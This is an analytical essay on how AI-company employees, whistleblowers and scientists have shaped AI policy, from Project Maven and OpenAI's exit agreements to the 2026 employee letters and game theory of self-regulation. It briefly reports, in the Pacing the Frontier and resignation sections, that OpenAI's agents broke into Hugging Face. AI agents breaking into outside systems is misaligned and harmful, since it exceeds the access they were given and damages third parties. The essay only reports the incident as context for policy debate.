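Belfield explained the successes of AI researchers' activism up to 2019 in two ways. He first treated the researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy aim. Such a community is more persuasive when:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- its members have access to decision-makers;
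- there are good data, and its aims are compatible with existing institutions;
- it gets involved early, or while the questions are still technical;
- it is credible and more united than its opponents.

Researchers met most of these conditions in 2020. They still have access to the heads of AI companies, and the subject is now more prominent. But Belfield warned that their influence might shrink as the terms of the debate became fixed and the subject became more political. Both have happened to some extent. There are now laws on frontier AI, and political committees spend tens of millions of dollars on elections to change those laws.

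His other analysis treats researchers as workers bargaining with an employer. Bargaining power here means the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield took five economic conditions from research on labour relations:

| Condition | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product needs constant maintenance and depends on public goodwill | Favourable to staff | Still favourable for consumer products such as ChatGPT |
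| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable, with few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Still mostly unfavourable |
| Production depends on skilled people | Favourable | Favourable for leading researchers, less so for people whose code AI can write |
| Demand for labour exceeds supply | Favourable, but might not last | Uneven, with high demand for top researchers and frequent layoffs elsewhere |
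| Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly favourable | Mixed |

AI now does much of the coding at frontier developers. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. This probably makes the few people who decide what the AI systems should work on more valuable, so their threats to leave carry more weight. Ordinary programmers probably have less leverage, and most signatures on a long letter come from ordinary employees.

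Events at Google show how the balance of power between employees and employers has changed. The company cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Belfield had cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. People are less likely to leave on principle if they doubt that they can find another job.

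In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) thought that resistance among AI workers seemed to have declined in recent years, and noted some evidence that large AI companies were doing more military work with fewer objections from staff. Two big letters in 2026 are some evidence to the contrary.

### Why some letters collapse

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that helps explain why similar groups can behave very differently. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join an action before that person will. Suppose 100 employees are considering whether to sign a letter, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which leads the employee with threshold 1 to sign, then the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

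Now suppose the employee with threshold 1 is slightly more cautious and has threshold 2. The first employee signs, but everybody else needs at least two signatures, so nobody else signs. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Managers who see a single signature may conclude that the staff don't care, even though a staff with almost identical opinions would have signed unanimously.

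Conditional signing can get all 100 employees to sign this letter. Each employee privately tells the organiser how many other signatures they require, and the organiser publishes nothing until there is a group large enough to satisfy everyone in it. If all 100 sign, each has 99 colleagues on the list, and nobody requires more than 99, so the organiser can publish all the names at once. Even an informal conversation might be enough. If the two employees with threshold 2 agree to sign together, there are three signatures, which brings in the employee with threshold 3 and then all the rest.

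Anonymity instead makes signing less dangerous. If it lowers everyone's threshold by one (except for the person already at zero), two people need only one earlier signature, so they follow the first signer and the letter again reaches 100 signatures. But readers may doubt names they cannot see. If colleagues count an anonymous signature as half a signature, the first one counts as only 0.5 and nobody follows. An organiser can reduce that doubt by checking that every anonymous signer works at the company.

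Fear of losing one's job has the opposite effect. If it raises every threshold among the original 100 employees by one, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody is willing to go first. Conditional signing does not help, because the most cautious person needs 100 other signatures and can get at most 99. Once that person drops out, the next most cautious needs 99 others and can get only 98, and so on until no one is left. A wave of layoffs could therefore stop a letter that most of the staff agree with.

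The model counts all signatures equally, but a letter signed by a chief scientist is much safer to join than one signed by three interns. It also leaves out how thresholds depend on the demand. People will sign a request for a review sooner than a threat to resign.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported on a discussion that had spread inside the company. By April more than 3,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen reportedly resigned.

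On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remark is good evidence that the protest mattered, because she was announcing the decision and giving her reason for it. A week later Google published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted international norms. It said it would continue other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

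Google could give up the contract without losing much money. It was reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million at first, although internal emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year. Google earned most of its money from advertising, and it needed the goodwill of researchers whom its competitors also wanted to hire. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also wrote letters that June opposing their companies' work for American immigration and border agencies, but Belfield does not count those letters among the clear successes.

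Google adopted both measures and carried them out, at least at first. It let the Maven contract expire. In October 2018 it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it said it could not be sure the work would conform to its principles. Google also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been the deciding reason.

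On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles after more than six years. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By then, other AI companies were seeking military work, and employees had less power to punish Google for dropping the pledge.

The protest did not stop Project Maven. Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. Belfield argued that the government and Google's managers had behaved as though only they had to agree, then discovered that the employees were also "veto players", people whose agreement is necessary for a change. But the employees could veto only Google's participation. The protest probably made a large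 difference to that, but it seems only to have delayed the Pentagon's use of AI.

Other protests at Google followed in 2018. Employees wrote a letter against Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China, and a Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. In November 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. Belfield thinks this contributed to Google's decision to stop making full-time employees take such disputes to private arbitration. But employees would need another leak and another letter to oppose each new project. Two of the people behind the Dragonfly letter had already called their efforts "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and complained that employees could not be the only safeguard.

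### The 2026 letters on military use

The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons led employees to write a more ambitious kind of letter, meant to hold several companies to one position. In "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees called on the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands Anthropic had refused.

The employees described the Pentagon's approach as a problem of missing information, much like Granovetter's. They said officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company, verified each signer's employment but let people withhold their names.

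The letter grew as the model would predict. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total soon passed 450, about half of them anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. That is still fewer than signed the Maven letter at Google alone, and Google's parent company now has more than twice as many employees as it did then.

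More than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position. A coalition of unions and worker groups at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked their employers to refuse too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

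The companies did not stand together. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. The wording it later added against domestic surveillance came closest to a concession, though the ChatGPT boycott may have prompted that as much as the letter did. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other companies in its classified systems. The Pentagon had found other suppliers, as it had after Google left Maven, though the agreements do not prove that Google accepted every use its employees had opposed.

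Anthropic's own position was still in dispute in November. The government had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which could stop military contractors from using its products. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, while the Washington court accepted that the company could influence its software in ways that posed a security risk. Both rulings concern the government's treatment of Anthropic, so neither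 obliges Google or OpenAI to do what their employees asked.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. These signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

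The signers feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They explained that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but anyone who cooperates alone does worse. Staff who forced their own company to stop would leave its competitors free to continue.

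Fortune (2026) called the open letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he did not know whether pacing would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race to survive. A stronger demand would probably have lost Ball's support, but the letter as written does not commit OpenAI to anything.

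Participation varied a great deal between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

At Anthropic, it is hard to call the letter employee pressure. The chief executive signed it, the company endorsed it the same day, and Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Signing was safe there, and some employees may even have felt they ought to sign. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, which could explain its high share of signers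 just as well. In Belfield's terms, the signers acted as a community of experts advising a government. They were not bargaining with their employers, since they asked them for nothing and made no threats.

The letter can more plausibly be called pressure at Google and Meta, where employees went further in public than their companies had. Google gave Metz and Ghaffary only a general statement about developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each signer can now see which senior people at rival companies agree, and executives who signed will find it harder to say later that nobody in the industry wants a slowdown.

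Some of the suspicion of the letter comes from the executives' involvement. Companies that lead a market can benefit from rules that hold back everyone else, and Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* objected that the government should have intervened before the companies entered an arms race with billions of dollars at stake, and expressed doubt that the country's current leaders would act.

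That doubt was reasonable. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, President Trump strongly opposes pacing and any binding AI regulation. In September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI instead called on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

By December the most concrete steps were voluntary. OpenAI published figures on how its initial training of models had improved and proposed using them as a measure for pacing, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

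These steps came after the letter, but they are weak evidence that it worked. Amodei had signed it, so his staff had little need to persuade him. When he called for a slower pace in September, the first reason he gave was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. Anthropic's staff would find it harder to influence the company if it wanted to shorten the 14-day wait because a competitor was catching up.

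## Individuals: whistleblowers, authors and scientists

Employees who cannot persuade enough colleagues to sign a letter can still act alone. Histories of reform often credit one person who did, but that person may only have been the first of several who would have done the same. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. If someone else would have published the same warning a year later, the first person to publish it may have brought the reform forward by only a year. Reform a year earlier can still save lives, and the earlier warning matters more if the opportunity for reform would have passed in the meantime.

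### What the deaths of national leaders show

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individuals make a difference by studying national leaders and economic growth. The economy affects who holds office, so comparing growth under different leaders would not isolate the leaders' own effect. American presidents, for example, are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, excluding assassinations, because the date of a heart attack or a plane crash is largely unrelated to the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, including 57 usable deaths.

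For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they divided the square of each change by the value expected from ordinary fluctuations. These ratios would average about 1 if leaders made no difference, but they averaged 1.312. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about √(0.312 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, assuming that successive leaders are no more alike than two picked at random. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

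The effect came from autocracies, where the same calculation gives 2.1 points. It was strongest where autocrats faced no political parties or legislature. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Elected leaders may still matter, because a party may replace a dead leader with somebody similar, in which case the method would find no effect. Identifying which leaders mattered is also much harder than showing that some did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant.

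Whistleblowers and authors hold no office, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The results suggest that they have the most effect when they persuade someone who can act without many others' consent, such as a chief executive or the head of an agency. Congress is much harder to influence because so many people can stop a bill.

### Ralph Nader and the car safety law of 1966

Congress passed a car safety law that many people credit to one author, Ralph Nader. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The book argued that car makers knew how to make crashes less deadly and had chosen not to. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car. Nader wrote that early models could suddenly go out of control because of their rear suspension.

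Some politicians had been working on car safety for years. In 1964 Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, got a law passed that set safety standards for cars the federal government bought. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in 1965, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. That July, Senator Robert Kennedy got General Motors executives to admit the company had spent only about $1 million on a type of safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit. Nader's book appeared four months later. President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a traffic safety bill on 2 March 1966.

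Within days, it emerged that General Motors had hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and sex life. The company admitted to the investigation on 9 March, saying it wanted to know whether he was connected with lawsuits over the Corvair. On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised Senate hearing. The book became a bestseller only after this.

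Johnson's original bill would have let the commerce secretary decide whether to set standards. The law Johnson signed in September required the government to set them, and it passed both chambers without a recorded vote against it. Elizabeth Drew, who covered the bill for the *Atlantic*, reported that members of Congress were outraged that a huge corporation had gone after a man for criticising it.

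Congress would probably have passed some law on car safety without the book, since the president and several senators already wanted one. The scandal mainly made the law stronger. The bill existed before the public had heard of Nader, just as the 1962 drug bill existed before the public had heard of Frances Kelsey. But Nader had also been supplying Ribicoff's staff with evidence, and the scandal itself depended on his writing, since the company would have had no reason to follow him if he had written nothing.

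Ralph Nader's influence did not depend on his being right about the Corvair. General Motors had already changed the car's suspension by the time *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out, and in 1972 federal tests found that the early models were no more likely to go out of control than similar cars. The 1966 safety law remained in force despite this finding. It led to mandatory seat belts and collapsible steering columns, and the agency that enforces it still exists. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 70% since 1966, though better roads, emergency medicine and laws against drunk driving account for part of that.

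### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to give departing employees an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

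The news site Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and had his signature on them. By 23 May OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism.

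Sayidali and colleagues say the company backed down in response to media coverage, which fits the dates. Kokotajlo's refusal made the story concrete, but other former employees supplied documents, and two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. The reform was also easy for OpenAI to make because the company gave up little, removed an obstacle to hiring, and needed no outside agreement.

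In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
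- not retaliate against people who go public after other methods have failed.

The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A developer could release a model that its own staff considered dangerous without breaking any law.

### The federal whistleblower bill

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the company's exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, took up the complaint. On 15 May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives AI companies' alleged use of restrictive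 severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, so the link between the agreements and the bill is unusually well documented.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or violations. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger would count as a violation, even if no other law covers it. This addresses the problem that the letter's signers had raised. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

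Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, but it stayed in the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, and supporters will have to introduce it again if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, includes protections for whistleblowers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who they cover. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not qualify.

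### Who detects fraud, and what it costs them

Research on corporate fraud offers some evidence on whether such laws would lead more people to come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed it.

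| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators outside finance | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees came first, even though detecting fraud was not their job, because they learn about it through their ordinary work. The researchers were strict about who counted as the source. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because it had started to expose the fraud before she did.

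In 82% of the cases in which an employee blew the whistle by name, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. In 45% of the cases that employees revealed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, and successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection against retaliation Congress passed in 2002 had any effect.

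This is a reason not to expect too much from Grassley's bill, which offers protection but no reward. The fraud rewards would be difficult to copy, though, because a warning about a dangerous model does not usually recover any money to fund a reward. The study included only frauds that came to light, and its data ended two years after the 2002 law.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Even under a strong law, someone would have to decide which account was true.

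### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had joined from OpenAI that summer, and wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

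Before Coxon, a safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in peril, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But Coxon resigned two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and eight weeks before an election. People still at Anthropic also backed him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

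Sceptics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no document and no hidden incident. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, repeats Sacks's argument and adds that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered "No, not yet". It also notes that people from established AI safety groups were among the first to share his posts. The sceptics are right that Coxon offered a forecast, whereas Kokotajlo had drawn attention to a contract that anybody could read once Vox had it. The help from campaigners is less damaging, since Nader had also worked with people who already wanted a law.

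Politicians responded within a day. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu cited them as another reason to pass his kill switch bill, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had also brought together three senators from opposite ends of the debate on one bill.

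The dates suggest that the insiders' warnings had a smaller effect. Lieu had introduced his bill in July, and the bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to bring to a vote dated from 2025. When the two senators wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September, they said the break-ins by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. Solender says the insiders' warnings revived existing proposals, which seems about right. He also reports that Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

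None of this produced a law in the following weeks. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill that would require developers to install an emergency off switch. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

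Two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but two of his other bills passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The House had no plans to act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. He had already signed the employees' letter in July, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than Amodei's opinion.

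### The scientists who paused their own experiments

Scientists can also influence a reform by telling officials who do not understand a new technology how dangerous it is. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into human gut bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

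Other scientists became concerned too, and after a conference in 1973 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The NIH created the committee that October.

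About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments. The NIH committee met the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976.

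The moratorium held, as far as anybody knows, and scientists had good reasons to respect it. It covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, before any company was earning money from the technique. The scientists who asked for the pause also paused their own work. Afterwards, the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law, by withholding grants.

That enforcement did not extend to private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Critics have argued that the Asilomar scientists wanted to regulate themselves, and that they set aside questions about biological weapons and ethics. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people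 had feared, and the looser guidelines are still in use.

AI researchers later used the same methods and venue. They met at Asilomar in January 2017 and drew up principles that several thousand researchers signed. In April 2018, as Belfield recounts, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university, KAIST, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon said it would not work on such weapons. A 2015 letter about autonomous weapons, eventually signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, had helped put the subject on the international agenda, but it did not lead to a ban.

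### The letters of 2023 and the British institute

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Early signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

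On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easier for companies to accept than the March letter because it did not call for any specific action. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had not signed the letter, signed the statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

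Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded the next day that he understood people's concern and that the government was looking at the issue carefully. A week later he announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the extinction statement and said he would set up an AI safety institute. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and leading developers agreed to let governments test their models.

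Sunak's quotation is good evidence that the statement helped him justify the policy, but weaker evidence that it gave him the idea. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street six days before they signed. He also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and a summit served that ambition. The investor Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, which became the institute. In April he had published an essay arguing for slowing the race to build "God-like AI".

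The institute depended on the companies' cooperation. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big developers had not yet given it pre-release access to their models. By the end of that year, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Sunak said in the October speech that he would not go further because Britain should not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand. That was an argument for an institute to study the models and against a moratorium. A British pause would also have applied to only one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, while its American competitors continued their work.

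The pause letter also lacked most of the conditions that had made the 1974 moratorium work. It covered the main product of a fast-growing industry, and most of its signers were asking other people to stop. No agency funded the research as the NIH funded biology, so none could end it by withholding grants. Sunak could create an institute with money and staff that his government controlled, but a pause needed the consent of rival companies and of at least two governments, in Washington and Beijing, that wanted to lead in AI.

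## Safety rules that companies set for themselves

A frontier developer can write a safety rule for itself without the consent of its rivals or any government. It may do so to forestall a law, since legislators are less likely to act if an industry seems to be handling a problem itself. It may also want to reassure customers nervous about giving an AI agent access to their systems, or employees who might otherwise leave. Some founders also believe in the rule. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and hoped that competitors would copy it. OpenAI published one within three months, and Google DeepMind within eight.

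Reputation matters most when the public is already suspicious of an industry. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they had emerged only in industries that people thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. A company that wants to avoid a law and one that sincerely fears its own technology may therefore publish much the same policy, and the difference between them appears when the policy becomes expensive to follow.

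### Why a company may break a promise it wanted to keep

Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others. The table shows this for two AI developers, A and B, that have both promised to test their models thoroughly before release. The numbers are hypothetical profits, with A's listed first.

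| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would rather both be cautious, which gives them 6 each, than both rush, which gives them 3 each. But if B is cautious, A gets 8 by rushing instead of 6. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing too and nothing by being cautious. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they both rush and get 3 each. Commentators saw this prisoner's dilemma in the employees' letter of July 2026.

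A penalty can change the choice, but only if somebody notices the violation. Suppose a company caught breaking its promise loses 5 points, through a fine or lost customers. If outsiders catch 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 1.5 points. Rushing against a cautious rival is then worth 6.5 points, which is still more than the 6 points for keeping the promise.

If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50%, the expected penalty is 2.5 points and rushing against a cautious rival earns only 5.5, which is less than caution would earn. Against a rival that rushes, caution still earns nothing and rushing earns 0.5. With these numbers, a company should keep its promise if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to keep its own, so it helps if each can see what the other is doing. At a detection rate of 80%, the expected penalty is 4 points and caution is better whatever the rival does.

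Companies can also punish each other for breaking a promise not to rush. If they face the same choice every year, and each will rush permanently once the other has rushed, a company that breaks its promise gains 2 points this year and loses 3 in every later year. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the company values next year's profit at least 40% as much as this year's. This condition is much harder to meet for an AI developer than for a supermarket if the developer expects whichever company automates AI research first to win permanently, because there may be no later years in which to punish the winner.

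The table applies only if both companies think a race is bad for them. A developer that does not believe in the danger may prefer racing to mutual caution, and then the two companies have no common interest in avoiding a race.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

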